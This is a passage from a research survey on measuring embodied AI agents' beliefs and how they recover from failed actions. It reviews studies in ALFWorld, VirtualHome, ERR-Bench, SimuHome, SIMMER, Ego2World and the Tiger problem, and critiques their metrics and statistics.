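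EVU raised success rates in every comparison on three household and science simulators. The average gain was 3.3 percentage points when the researchers changed only the prompt, using DeepSeek V3.2, and 10.4 points when they trained small Qwen models to follow the procedure. Some prompting gains were small. On the 134 ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar rooms, ReAct rose from 47.6% to 49.8%, about three more tasks. The largest gain was on unfamiliar science tasks, where one trained model rose from 13.7% to 45.3%.

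Extra text alone does not seem to account for the improvement. Prompting the agent to reflect several times used more reasoning tokens than EVU (153 against 138) and gave 46.3%. Wang and colleagues think EVU works because the agent commits to a prediction before it sees the new observation. In their formula, however, the estimating step takes that observation as an input, and the printed ALFWorld prompt has the agent state the expectation and the observation together. The benefit may come from having to compare the two.

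With EVU, the True Belief Values in the 100 cases became positive. But the agent's corrected description was already in the prompt by the final measurement, so the probe may have measured little more than the model's ability to read that description.

### Inferring belief from action

A researcher can also infer the agent's beliefs from what it does rather than what it says. If it goes straight to the dishwasher, it probably thinks the mug is there. This method works with any agent and does not disturb it, but one action can fit several beliefs. An agent that returns to the empty counter may have forgotten that it looked there, may think someone has put the mug back, or may be passing through.

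*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks designed so that an agent's actions reveal more about what it believes. The agent first explores a small grid world without a goal, then faces a changed version of it. There it must fill in a hidden part of a scene, report when the world started to behave differently, or plan how to reach a given arrangement. On 129 such tasks, 517 people substantially outperformed five leading models of the time. Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in exploration and belief updating. The tasks mainly test whether an agent has learned the rules of a world. In a kitchen version, the tester could cover part of the counter and ask the agent what is there.

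Agents can also act against the beliefs they state. In November 2026, Sin and colleagues had three small vision-language models list, before each action, the answers they still thought possible in tasks that included puzzles and searches in simulated kitchens. On turns when the evidence was insufficient and the model had listed several answers, the untrained models still gave a final answer 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the tasks. The final answer alone would not have shown that the model still considered other answers possible.

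However, when a written line named one answer and the model then answered, it gave that answer at least 96% of the time.

#### Better decisions without better beliefs

Sin and colleagues then trained the models with a method they call reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs. The simulator computes the ideal belief at each turn and rewards the model for gathering more evidence while several answers remain possible, and for answering once the evidence is sufficient. Lucky guesses earn nothing extra, and the written line does not affect the reward. After training, the models answered against their own line on only 0.1% to 2.2% of such turns, and their accuracy averaged 17.1 points higher than that of untrained models that wrote no line.

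The table shows results on new games of the kinds used in training. A line is exact if it names all the answers the evidence allows and no others. The untrained models here also wrote a line.

| Model | Exact lines: untrained | Exact lines: trained | Accuracy: untrained | Accuracy: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 47.8% | 60.3% | 38.1% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 46.8% | 41.0% | 24.5% | 36.2% |
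| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.4% | 45.5% | 23.9% | 31.1% |

After training, two of the models answered more questions correctly, although fewer of their lines were exact. The trained models kept going for longer and so reached situations with more evidence to interpret. When Sin and colleagues compared only situations that both the trained and untrained versions had reached, the trained version's lines were exact more often in every setting. Researchers comparing two agents' average belief scores should make the same correction. Formatting can also distort the average. Qwen3.5-4B improved because it wrote fewer unreadable lines, which fell from 29.5% to 1.3% of turns.

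Rewarding the line directly did not improve the model's task accuracy. With the same amount of training data, a reward for accurate lines raised Qwen3-VL-4B's share of exact lines from 39% to 57%, but its task accuracy hardly changed on these games and fell from 55.5% to 45.8% on the kitchen tasks. The model also became more likely to answer too soon. When its line named one answer but the evidence still allowed several, it answered 95% of the time, compared with 44% without the extra reward.

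This kind of scoring requires a simulator with known rules and starting probabilities, which a household test has. If the starting probabilities are uneven, the agent would need to report probabilities, because a plain list of possible answers can't express a belief such as 0.7 for the dishwasher and 0.3 for the cupboard.

### Whether asking changes the agent

Asking an agent to state its beliefs can change its behavior. Before any training, models were 3.8 points more accurate on average when they wrote a line stating their beliefs, and they did better in eight of nine settings. The largest gain was for Qwen3.5-4B, from 26.5% to 38.1% on the puzzle games, where it also gathered evidence twice as often before answering. The harness deleted the models' earlier reasoning but kept the last belief line, so the line may have served partly as a notepad. The effect could be smaller in agents that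 keep their reasoning.

Sin and colleagues' harness prompted each agent once, before accepting its first answer, to check whether the evidence was enough. This raised the untrained models' accuracy by 6 to 11 points on the kitchen tasks but made little difference on the others.

Asking questions during the live episode can change how the agent behaves, so the resulting belief score describes an agent that has to answer such questions. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time without questions and 70% with them, the score describes the agent that succeeds 70% of the time. Asking a copy leaves the original undisturbed, and a researcher can compare the copy's answers with what the original does next, much as Wang and colleagues did with written thoughts. It also takes more computation. Five questions after each of 30 steps means 150 extra answers per episode, so it makes sense to ask only when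 a relevant belief should have changed, such as after a refused action.

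## Measuring recovery from failed actions

When an agent tries to take a mug from a closed dishwasher, the command fails. To recover, the agent must notice the failure, work out that the door is closed, open it, and go back to moving the mug. It can go wrong at any of these steps, so it makes sense to measure each one.

| Step | Measure | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | Repeat rate: the share of failed actions that the agent immediately requests again | The log |
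| Find the false belief | The share of failures after which the agent is right about the precondition that failed | A belief store, or answers from a copy of the agent |
| Repair the situation | The share of failures after which the precondition holds or the plan no longer needs it, and the steps this takes | The hidden state |
| Resume the task | Recovery rate: among episodes with at least one failed action, the share that still end in success | The final state |

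For example, an agent requests the mug at steps 6 and 7, and the simulator rejects both requests. The agent looks in the sink at step 8, opens the dishwasher at step 9 and takes the mug at step 10. It repeated one of its two failed requests, so its repeat rate is 50%. The repair, opening the dishwasher, came three steps after the first rejection, and the agent resumed its task one step later.

Immediately repeating a failed action is pointless only if a refused action leaves the kitchen unchanged. If a robot's grip sometimes slips, trying again is sensible. A low repeat rate doesn't prove that the agent took the failure into account. The agent may walk to the table and try to put down a mug it never picked up, so a researcher should also count actions that would make sense only if the failed one had worked.

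Agents often get the cause of a failure wrong. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents write lessons for later use from ALFWorld tasks they had failed, then checked the lessons by hand. GPT-5.6 Sol missed the cause or gave an unsupported one in 31.0% of the reviewed lessons, and Qwen3.5-27B did so in 38.6% to 46.5%, depending on how the system stored its lessons. These agents had an unusually hard job, because nobody told them that the attempt had failed and each model got only tasks it had already failed three times. An agent that has just read feedback such as "the dishwasher is closed" should be much better at identifying the cause.

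### Why the recovery rate misleads on its own

Agent A fails an action in 20 of 100 episodes and recovers in 10 of them. Agent B fails an action in 60 episodes and recovers in 36. Both succeed in every other episode. B has the higher recovery rate, 60% against 50%, but completes fewer tasks:

success = share without a failure × success in those + share with a failure × recovery rate

- A: 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.90
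- B: 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.76

B ranks first if a report gives only the recovery rate. The report should also give the other quantities in the formula, including success in episodes without a failure, because an agent that can hardly do the chores will rarely succeed after a refused action, however sensibly it responds.

### Recovery in small and larger models

The clearest figures for household tasks come from *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, August 2026), which used three sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 as baselines for its own system. The models chose one action at a time from first-person images, with extended reasoning switched off. They had 20 steps for each of 200 tasks in VirtualHome, a simulator of furnished apartments, and 55 steps for each of 134 tasks in the 3D version of ALFWorld. After a failed action, the model received a message that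 the action was "invalid or unreachable" and that it should try a different one.

All figures in the table are percentages. The last column is not in the paper but follows from its success rates.

| Simulator and model size | Episodes with a failed action | Repeat rate | Recovery rate | Success without a failed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirtualHome, 4B | 64.5 | 74.5 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| VirtualHome, 9B | 53.5 | 33.0 | 9.3 | 10.8 |
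| VirtualHome, 27B | 29.0 | 8.3 | 37.9 | 72.5 |
| ALFWorld, 4B | 73.9 | 71.8 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| ALFWorld, 9B | 79.9 | 41.7 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| ALFWorld, 27B | 75.4 | 18.4 | 25.7 | 30.3 |

Larger models repeated themselves much less and recovered more often. In VirtualHome, the repeat rate fell from 74.5% for the smallest model to 8.3% for the largest, and the recovery rate rose from 5.4% to 37.9%. Albinhassan and colleagues conclude that scale substantially improves recovery.

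The 4B model succeeded in 7 of the 129 VirtualHome episodes with a failed action and in only 4 of the 71 without one (last column), so its low recovery rate mostly reflects how bad it was at the chores. The same goes for the 9B model, and in ALFWorld even the 27B model did only slightly better when nothing failed. Only the 27B model in VirtualHome did much better without a failed action, and part of that gap may exist because harder tasks produce more failures. The fall in the repeat rate is better evidence of a change in how the models respond to failure, since it doesn't depend on whether they could finish the task.

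Counting repeated failed requests also misses agents that get stuck in other ways. Albinhassan and colleagues counted an episode as a persistent loop if it had five identical requests in a row or six steps alternating between two actions. In VirtualHome, the 9B model looped in 79.5% of all its episodes, compared with 45.5% for the 4B model, although it repeated failed requests less than half as often. They suggest that the 4B model reached the limit on failed actions and was stopped before it could loop. But reaching the limit ended only 16% of the 4B model's episodes, so it can't account for the whole difference.

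Embodied-R1.5, a model trained for robots, repeated 4.6% of its failed requests in VirtualHome, but it looped in 58.0% of episodes and had a recovery rate of 0.7%. In one printed episode, it failed to operate an appliance and then kept turning its view back and forth.

Gemini 3 Flash completed 91.0% of the VirtualHome tasks and 50.8% of the ALFWorld tasks in the same setup, but the paper has no repeat or recovery figures for it. The table therefore covers only fairly small models without reasoning, and today's strongest agents probably respond to failures much better than these models do.

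### How long recovery takes

The best data on the timing of recovery come from computer use rather than kitchens. In *When to Intervene?* (October 2026), Duan, Jia and colleagues marked 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents browsing the web and using desktop programs. Two language models proposed the labels and three researchers checked them. The labels record when each error began, when the agent visibly recognised it, and when the agent had corrected it. In one run, an agent selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure airport field at step 3. It noticed at step 5 and was back on the airline's site at step 8.

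The agents recovered from 725 of the errors, or 52%. In 172 of those cases, they resolved the mistake as they carried on without visibly recognising it, so not every recovery follows all four steps.

The median recovery took two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, though the slowest took 78 and 48. These medians leave out every error that the agent never fixed, which makes recovery look faster than it is. In the desktop tasks, agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors. If the other 543 are ranked as slower than any recovery, the median error is the 601st fastest, which took longer to fix than about 91% of the recovered errors. In the web tasks, agents recovered from only 33% of errors, so the median error was never fixed. A better measure is the share of all errors that the agent fixes within a set number of steps, such as five.

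Duan and colleagues also compared recovery with task completion in the 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none.

These figures fit the idea that recovery helps, but they don't show how much, because an easy task makes both recovery and completion more likely. Every run in the middle group also had at least two errors, since an agent can't partly recover from a single error, and this may be why that group did no better than the group with no recoveries. One run in five succeeded although the agent had fixed nothing, so some of the errors evidently didn't affect the result.

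Agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of a type they had already recovered from in the same run, compared with 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that the earlier experience helped. It may have, but some types of error are also easier to fix, and an agent that has fixed one error of an easy type will probably fix the next. One could separate these explanations by looking at later errors of the same type after a failed recovery attempt.

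### Starting every agent from the same error

Even when agents attempt the same tasks, they make different mistakes, so their recovery rates describe different sets of problems. Comparing two agents' rates can be misleading when some failures, such as closed doors, are easy to put right and others, such as mix-ups between similar objects, are hard.

| | Closed doors | Mixed-up objects | Recovery rate |
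|---|---|---|---|
| A, own failures | 4 of 5 (80%) | 6 of 15 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| B, own failures | 35 of 50 (70%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| A, same 100 errors | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| B, same 100 errors | 35 of 50 (70%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

Agent A is better at recovering from both kinds of failure. It has a lower recovery rate on its own failures only because it avoids most of the ones that are easy to recover from. If the experimenter creates 100 errors and starts both agents from each, A recovers from 60% of them and the other agent from 40%.

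The overall figure depends on the experimenter's chosen mix of errors, so it helps to report results for each kind of error separately. This design also gives A no credit for avoiding mistakes, so the agents still need to run ordinary episodes.

#### ERR-Bench: saved mistakes

*Replan for Error Recovery* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in ERR-Bench, which tests a simulated robot arm on sorting objects into containers. A script carries out part of a task, introduces an error and saves the complete scene. Of the 1,503 saved scenes, 501 contain errors, divided equally among three types: a wrongly handled object, an arm that blocks the camera, and a missing object or container. Every model starts from the same scenes.

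The paper's recovery rate is the share of errors that the model corrects, which this report calls the repair step. A stricter measure also requires the model to finish the task without mistakes such as grasping an irrelevant object. The table gives both as percentages, along with strict completion over all 1,503 scenes. Wang and colleagues trained ERR-VLM, a small model based on Qwen3-VL-2B, on recovery in this simulator.

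| Model | Error corrected | Error corrected and task strictly completed | Strict completion, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 57.69 | 26.55 | 27.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.10 | 11.78 | 15.44 |
| ERR-VLM | 65.47 | 22.16 | 20.89 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 26.95 | 0.40 | 2.06 |

GPT-5.6 Sol corrected about half of the errors but completed only about a quarter of those tasks cleanly. Wang and colleagues stress this drop, which occurs in every model. The error itself seems not to have been the main cause, since Qwen3.8-Max did almost as well from a scene with an error as it did overall (last column). These models seldom finished any task without a mistake. Each had a limit of 500 reasoning tokens, which may have held back the stronger ones.

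Results for individual error types show why a repair measure needs checking. When an object or container was missing, the untrained 2B model corrected 64.67% of the errors, more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 55.09%, but strictly completed none of those tasks. A model can apparently pass this check without understanding much. Every model was instructed to move the arm to its home position when the camera was blocked, so the test for that error partly measures instruction following. Qwen3.8-Max corrected 85.63% of these errors, and several small models corrected none.

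A test of belief correction needs more than a saved scene. An agent that starts in a scene where the knife is in the wrong box never believed that it was in the right one. To test whether the agent gives up a false belief, the experimenter also has to supply the history that led to that belief, as EgoVine can when it restores a saved kitchen. The agent would then read about actions it did not choose, but every agent would have the same evidence.

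#### Alpha: faults during the run

In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) introduced four kinds of fault while a simulated robot arm was moving a block. The robot planned from an out-of-date position, lost its grip, reached for a point beyond its range, or received a corrupted plan. Llama-3, an older open model, wrote the plans in 75 episodes. A script with perfect knowledge of the scene wrote them in another 75 with the same starting positions, faults and random seeds.

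The script succeeded in 48 episodes and Llama-3 in 33. The whole difference came from the 15 episodes with corrupted plans. The corruption affected only text, which the script doesn't produce, so the script could not fail in those episodes. In the other 60 episodes, both planners succeeded in the same 33.

Joy concludes that Llama-3 had no reasoning deficit under physical faults, but the experiment could hardly have detected one, because both planners wrote a complete plan at the start and neither could try again after dropping the block. With either planner, every episode whose only fault was an out-of-date position succeeded, and every episode with an unreachable target failed. When the grip could slip, the shared random seed determined whether it did. Unlike ERR-Bench, Alpha therefore measures whether a plan survives a fault rather than what a model does after one.

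Its scripted partner is still worth copying. If a fully informed script with the same actions also fails after a fault, the agent's failure is no evidence about its ability to recover. The script must be able to replan, and it must encounter every fault that the agent does.

Alpha also shows why the log should record whether a fault took effect. Joy requested delays of up to 1.5 seconds in the robot's view of the block, but the simulator had stored only half a second of history, and the resulting 2.5 cm error was small enough for the gripper to tolerate. At the lowest setting for corrupted plans, the formula gives each plan a 46% chance of corruption, so five in a row would be corrupted only about 2% of the time, yet all five plans failed.

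### Errors that produce no message

All of these measures start from a known failure, but some mistakes produce no error. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes both kinds of mistake in a simulated smart home, where an agent operates lights, air conditioners and washing machines by sending commands. If the agent tries to set a fan's speed before switching the fan on, it gets an error immediately. In tests of four models on such direct requests, more than 40% of the successful episodes included a recovery from an invalid command.

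When the agent schedules a command, such as turning on a lamp in ten minutes, the simulator confirms only that it has stored the schedule. If the command later fails, the simulator does not notify the agent. Seo and colleagues designed it this way because conditions in a real home can change before the command runs.

GPT-4.1 got two kinds of second chance at the 85 scheduling tasks it had failed. In the first, the simulator prompted the model to check the home for itself every five simulated minutes and again just after the scheduled time. In the second, the model received a message that the device was not in the expected state.

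| Type of schedule | Failed tasks | Recovered by checking | Recovered when told |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a set time | 25 | 2 | 15 |
| When an appliance finishes | 27 | 5 | 15 |
| Two appliances coordinated | 33 | 0 | 22 |
| All | 85 | 7 (8%) | 52 (61%) |

GPT-4.1 could inspect the home and correct it in both conditions, and the message did not have to explain the cause. So in many of these tasks, the model could fix the problem but had not noticed it. Some of the 52 might have succeeded on any second attempt, and a group that simply started again would have shown this. Seo and colleagues treat 61% as an upper limit because a real home has nobody to report such failures. In a simulator, though, it is easy to run both conditions and measure noticing separately from repair.

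GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025. The recovery experiments did not include GPT-5.1, a later reasoning model. Across the three types of scheduling task, GPT-5.1 completed 56% to 72% of tasks at the first attempt, compared with 34% to 50% for GPT-4.1.

A slow effect can also look like a failure. GPT-4.1 often set lamps to brighten over two or three seconds, but the simulator checked them immediately. On one set of tasks, waiting three seconds before checking raised the model's success rate from 44% to 62%. An agent that checks too early could likewise try to repair something that was working.

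#### Mistakes that surface later

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies latent failures, which are mistakes that violate no precondition, unlike immediate failures, which violate one. In its symbolic kitchen, an agent can slice raw chicken on a board and then chop salad vegetables on the same board. Every action succeeds, but the salad is contaminated. The simulator tracks contamination from step to step and checks the final state for problems such as unsafe food and appliances left on.

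Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each wrote plans for 100 cooking tasks. Between 29% and 56% of their plans contained a latent failure, and no model wrote more than 17 plans without any failure. The next table shows GPT-5.4's average number of failures per plan under several methods.

| Method | Immediate | Latent | Plans without any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan, no feedback | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
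| ReAct, with feedback after each step | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |
| Whole plan, predicting and checking each step | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |

Feedback almost eliminated immediate failures, but there were more latent ones. Lu and colleagues think the extra actions during replanning created more chances for contamination. A recovery rate based on refused actions would miss nearly all of the latent failures. With ReAct, GPT-5.4 had about six immediate failures in 100 plans, but 90 of the plans had something wrong.

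Latent failures can have causes other than poor belief tracking. When GPT-5.4 had to track the state of the kitchen without checking for hazards, its immediate failures fell to 0.69 per plan, but its latent failures stayed at 1.13. Checking for hazards without tracking the state cut latent failures to 0.55. Many of them seem to have come from overlooking hygiene rather than losing track of the chopping board. A test of belief correction should therefore use silent errors that the agent can discover by looking, such as a lamp that is still off, and count steps from when the evidence becomes available.

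Some errors can't be undone. In SIMMER, washing the board afterwards does not make the salad safe, and 20% to 45% of the models' original plans contained an irreversible failure. To identify these cases, a researcher can save the state just after the error and run a fully informed script from there. If the script can't reach the goal, the episode should count against the agent's task success score but not its recovery score.

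## Separating belief errors from planning errors

Suppose an agent sees a mug in the dishwasher at step 4 but is still searching the cupboards for one when it runs out of steps at step 30. It may have forgotten what it saw. Its belief store may have held the right location, but the harness left it out of the prompt. Or the prompt may have contained the location, and the model chose a poor action anyway. The logged actions and the score are the same in all three cases.

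Measuring an agent's beliefs narrows down why it failed, but an agent can hold a correct belief without using it. To find the cause, a researcher has to change one thing, rerun the task and see whether the agent succeeds.

### Five comparisons

One option is to make the whole task visible, so that every observation lists everything in the kitchen. An agent that still fails with all this information may plan badly or misunderstand the rules, or the task may be broken. The agent should still have to walk to the dishwasher and open it, because otherwise the visible version would also require fewer steps. *CubeBench*, a test based on the Rubik's Cube, includes a similar comparison, with tiers that range from full to partial information.

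A researcher can also give the agent the true state just once, right before a bad choice, as Wang and colleagues did in their study of belief inertia. If the agent then chooses well, a false or missing belief probably caused the original bad choice.

The opposite intervention is to erase the agent's memory. If the agent then succeeds less often, it was relying on that memory. If its success rate does not change, the agent may not have used its memory, the tasks may not have required it, or the harness may have supplied the same information another way.

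Supplying an exact belief changes the task less than supplying the true state. The simulator computes this belief, and the harness passes it to the agent. The agent still doesn't know where the mug is and has to search for it, but it no longer has to remember where it has looked or work out what that implies.

The remaining comparison replaces the model's planning with a classical planner, a conventional search program that plans from the agent's own belief store. If the planner succeeds where the model failed, the store was good enough. The researcher has to decide how the planner should treat missing facts. Many planners treat anything unrecorded as false, so if the store has no entry for the mug, they would plan as if there were no mug.

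| Result | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| The agent fails even when everything is visible | Planning, knowledge of the rules, or a broken task |
| It succeeds when everything is visible but fails with an exact belief | Searching under uncertainty, or too few steps |
| It succeeds with an exact belief but fails with its own | Remembering or interpreting what it saw |
| A classical planner succeeds with the agent's own belief | The model's planning |
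| Erasing the memory changes nothing | The comparison can't detect a memory problem on these tasks |

In practice the results are success rates, and the effects of two changes need not add up. Suppose an agent completes 50 of 100 tasks, and a researcher tries every combination of belief and planner:

| | Model plans | Classical planner plans |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own belief | 50 | 60 |
| Exact belief | 70 | 90 |

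Supplying the exact belief lets the agent solve 20 more tasks when the model plans and 30 more when the program plans. Using both the exact belief and the program planner gains 40 tasks, ten more than the separate gains of 20 and 10 combined. The number of failures due to belief therefore depends on the planner, so a report should give results for all four combinations of belief and planner. The last ten failures may be tasks in which even a sensible search runs out of steps, and a run with the kitchen fully visible would help confirm that.

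### Ego2World's first memory results

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported that an agent with belief memory succeeded on 42 of 47 tasks (0.89), while one without it succeeded on 32 (0.68). Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The memory agent failed only five tasks, so the other agent can have outperformed it on at most five. In that case, the memory agent did better on 15 tasks and worse on 5. If the agents were equally good and the tasks independent, a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur only about 4% of the time. The tasks are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

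It is much less clear that memory caused the gap. In the comparison of feedback interfaces, which used the same 47 tasks, the Flow agent without memory or visual queries succeeded on 44 and the template planner on 43, both slightly more than the memory agent. The memory agent in the 0.89 comparison is probably the same run as the agent called Flow-Memory, since the two have the same success rate, action validity and overlap with the recorded actions. Its closest counterpart is the Flow agent without memory. The agent with 32 successes must have differed from that Flow agent in some way other than memory.

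Cheng and colleagues also compared the memory agent, which had a success rate of 0.8936, with a model that wrote its whole plan in advance (0.43) and one that reacted to feedback without a lasting belief (0.64). They describe this as a comparison on 92 tasks, but 0.8936 matches 42 successes out of 47 and no whole number of successes out of 92. The memory agent's score therefore seems to come from the smaller set of 47 tasks, which may have been easier.

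Another experiment varied the type of memory on 17 tasks. An agent that stored only a graph of objects succeeded on 13, one that stored only its past actions succeeded on 14, and one that stored both succeeded on 15. The agent with both did 12 percentage points better than the one with only the graph (95% interval −8 to +29) and 6 points better than the one with only past actions (−24 to +35). Neither difference is statistically significant. In the only paired test of memory against no memory, which used longer episodes, the agent with memory did slightly worse. None of these tests covered the 42–32 result.

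Memory had a much clearer effect on how often the agents looked around. In a study of 197 tasks in 48 continuing episodes, Cheng and colleagues compared agents with no memory, a store limited to 20 objects with some forgetting, and an unlimited store. On the first task of an episode, all three agents averaged 7.4 visual queries, as expected, because all started with an empty memory. On the second task, the agent without memory made 7.9 queries, compared with 2.4 for the agent with the limited store and 3.2 for the agent with the unlimited store.

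The limited store had the highest task success of the three. The unlimited store had the highest action validity, and the agent without memory came slightly closer to the recorded actions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that in the more complex kitchen, half-prepared food and similar-looking ingredients filled the unlimited store with stale or ambiguous entries. This is plausible, but testing it directly would mean removing only the stale entries and running the tasks again.

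### The paired study of October 2026

The October study is a much cleaner test of memory. Cheng and colleagues compared a belief store that lasted a whole episode with one cleared after each group of actions, and kept the tasks, starting kitchens, prompts, limits and scoring the same in both conditions. They ran Qwen-Plus, with optional reasoning switched off, on 51 tasks in 22 episodes across seven scenes.

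| Measure | Lasting store | Cleared store | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 6 of 51 | 6 of 51 | 0 points (−6.4 to +6.3) |
| Action validity | 45.9% | 41.8% | +4.15 points (+0.1 to +7.8) |
| Visual queries | 95 | 976 | −881 (−1,106 to −651) |
| Tokens | 27.1 million | 23.6 million | +3.6 million (+1.8 to +5.5 million) |

Success was far lower than in May, largely because the scoring had changed. The number of queries clearly fell, and the drop appeared in every quarter of the episodes. Repeated queries about the same area fell from 370 to two. The gain in action validity is less certain, because its interval almost reaches zero. Memory also made the agent's prompts longer, adding about 4,000 tokens for each visual query avoided.

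The equal success rates don't prove that memory has no effect on completion. The interval allows for a gain or loss of about three tasks. Both agents failed 43 of the tasks and both succeeded on four, so the study had only four tasks on which they differed:

| Task | Lasting store: actions accepted | Cleared store: actions accepted | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add squash | 16 of 21 (76%) | 13 of 17 (76%) | Lasting |
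| Drain rice and serve | 108 of 278 (39%) | 61 of 212 (29%) | Lasting |
| Prepare mushrooms | 85 of 122 (70%) | 26 of 46 (57%) | Cleared |
| Wrap tortilla leftovers | 23 of 71 (32%) | 20 of 30 (67%) | Cleared |

### Better conduct, same result

The mushroom task shows how an agent can have a larger share of its actions accepted and still fail. With the lasting store, the agent made 80 attempts in the final group of actions and the simulator accepted 74, but the run hit its limit before the agent finished the group. With the cleared store, the simulator accepted a smaller share of the agent's actions, but the agent ended with clean mushrooms.

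An agent might have to put a clean mug on the table. Without memory, it makes 20 attempts, 12 of which fail because it tries to take the mug from the wrong places, and it puts the mug on the table dirty. With memory, it makes 10 attempts, 2 of which fail, and again puts the mug down dirty. Memory raises its action validity from 40% to 80%, but the agent fails the task both times because it never washes the mug.

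Memory can raise success only on tasks that the agent would otherwise fail by forgetting something. In Ego2World, forgetting often did little harm. The agent whose memory store was cleared could look again, and it averaged only one visual query for every four groups of actions, well under its limit. The step-by-step instructions also left it less to remember, and the simulator's repairs could send it to the right drawer even if it had forgotten where to look.

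This last possibility is easy to test by running both agents again without repairs. If the agent with the cleared store then falls behind, the repairs had been compensating for its lost memory. A tighter limit on visual queries would similarly test whether looking again had compensated for that loss. The experiment should also use tasks that the model can complete at least half the time when everything is visible. If neither agent can complete 43 of the 51 tasks, those 43 can't show a difference in completion.

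### Giving the agent an exact belief

In September 2026, Kumar and colleagues supplied beliefs to agents without changing their underlying models. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with two prompting methods, in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and BabyAI, a grid game in which the agent sees only the cells in its field of view. A hand-written program tracked the beliefs, and the agent could query it for an object's possible locations without using up a step.

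Kumar and colleagues compared four versions of each agent: one without help, one that could ask about the belief, one with a simulator, and one with both. The simulator checked whether a proposed action was valid and, if not, let the agent choose again without losing a step. It did not predict what the agent would see next. In ScienceWorld, the game itself checked each action, so the verdicts were always right.

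The agents with both kinds of help outperformed the unaided agents in every setting, and generally outperformed agents with only one kind. The results are curves of the reward an agent had earned after each fraction of its step limit, so an improvement can mean more completed tasks, faster completion or both.

Testing the belief and the simulator separately helps to locate the errors. In ALFWorld, Llama with the ReAct prompting method improved with either one, and the gains compounded when it had both. It apparently made mistakes about both where objects were and the preconditions of actions. In BabyAI, Sonnet 4.6 gained substantially from the belief but little from the simulator, probably because it seldom proposed invalid actions. It had little room to improve in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, where the belief made it only slightly faster.

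An agent may gain from a supplied belief even if it had tracked the world well. In ALFWorld, some of the gain may again come from the game's placement rules, so a fairer comparison would put those rules in every agent's prompt. A lack of gain is also ambiguous, because the agent decided when to ask for the belief. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with access to a perfect simulator often failed to use it or misused its answers. A researcher can rule out the first of these failures by putting the belief in the prompt at every step.

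#### The Tiger problem

*Belief-State Engine* takes that approach and also hides the history from the language model. At each step, a separate program updates the probabilities, and the model gets only those and a fixed description of the task, so forgetting can't explain a bad choice.

In the experiments, GPT-4o played the Tiger problem, a standard small POMDP. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door costs 100, and listening costs 1 and points to the correct side 85% of the time. After one sound, the probability that the tiger is on that side is 0.85, so opening the other door is worth

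0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points

on average. If a second sound agrees, the probability rises to 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and opening the door is worth about +6.7. A good player therefore listens again before opening a door.

| Version of GPT-4o | Safe door opened | Extra listens | Average discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.0 |
| Belief written in its own words | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.0 |
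| Exact probabilities | 38 of 40 | 1.45 | +3.1 |

The first two versions always opened a door immediately. *Belief-State Engine* attributes the difference to having an explicit probabilistic belief. But the version with only the latest observation had heard just one sound when it chose, so it had not lost any evidence. It either failed to turn "85% accurate" into a probability or failed to weigh that probability against the 100-point penalty, and the second failure is a planning error. Putting the probability in the prompt may have improved the decision as much as it improved the belief.

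The gain is also less certain than it appears in the table. When the same version with exact probabilities played again on 25 random seeds, it opened the safe door in 21 games, or 84%, compared with 95% in the main run and 80% for the other versions. The 95% interval for its average return, −4.4 to +8.2, includes zero, although the text accompanying the results states that it does not. Repeating an unchanged condition, as happened here, takes little effort and shows how large a difference can arise by chance.

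In another check, the program stopped using the observations, so the probabilities stayed at 50–50. GPT-4o then kept listening until time ran out in 23 of 25 games, which is good evidence that it was acting on the supplied belief. A household test could check this too by supplying a deliberately wrong belief.

The larger task was a simulated computer network with six machines, each either vulnerable or not, which gives 64 possible states. The version that described its belief in words had the highest average return (7.9, against −2.8 with exact probabilities and −5.4 with only the latest observation), but the intervals overlap heavily. The abstract lists six comparison methods and ten variations of the engine, but the paper reports results for only two comparison methods and three variations. These results don't establish whether exact probabilities help GPT-4o on tasks much larger than the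 two-door problem.

### When the agent already has the information

Many agents predict the result of each action before choosing one. If this helps, the reason might seem to be that the model has a good picture of the hidden world. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, November 2026) tested that explanation by changing only the note attached to each possible action.

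The test used 1,590 decisions from ALFWorld, each with four possible actions, one of which could not succeed. A model rated each action from 1 to 9, and the agent chose the action with the highest rating. A classical planner with full knowledge of the house determined the correct choice. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, and each wrote its own predictions.

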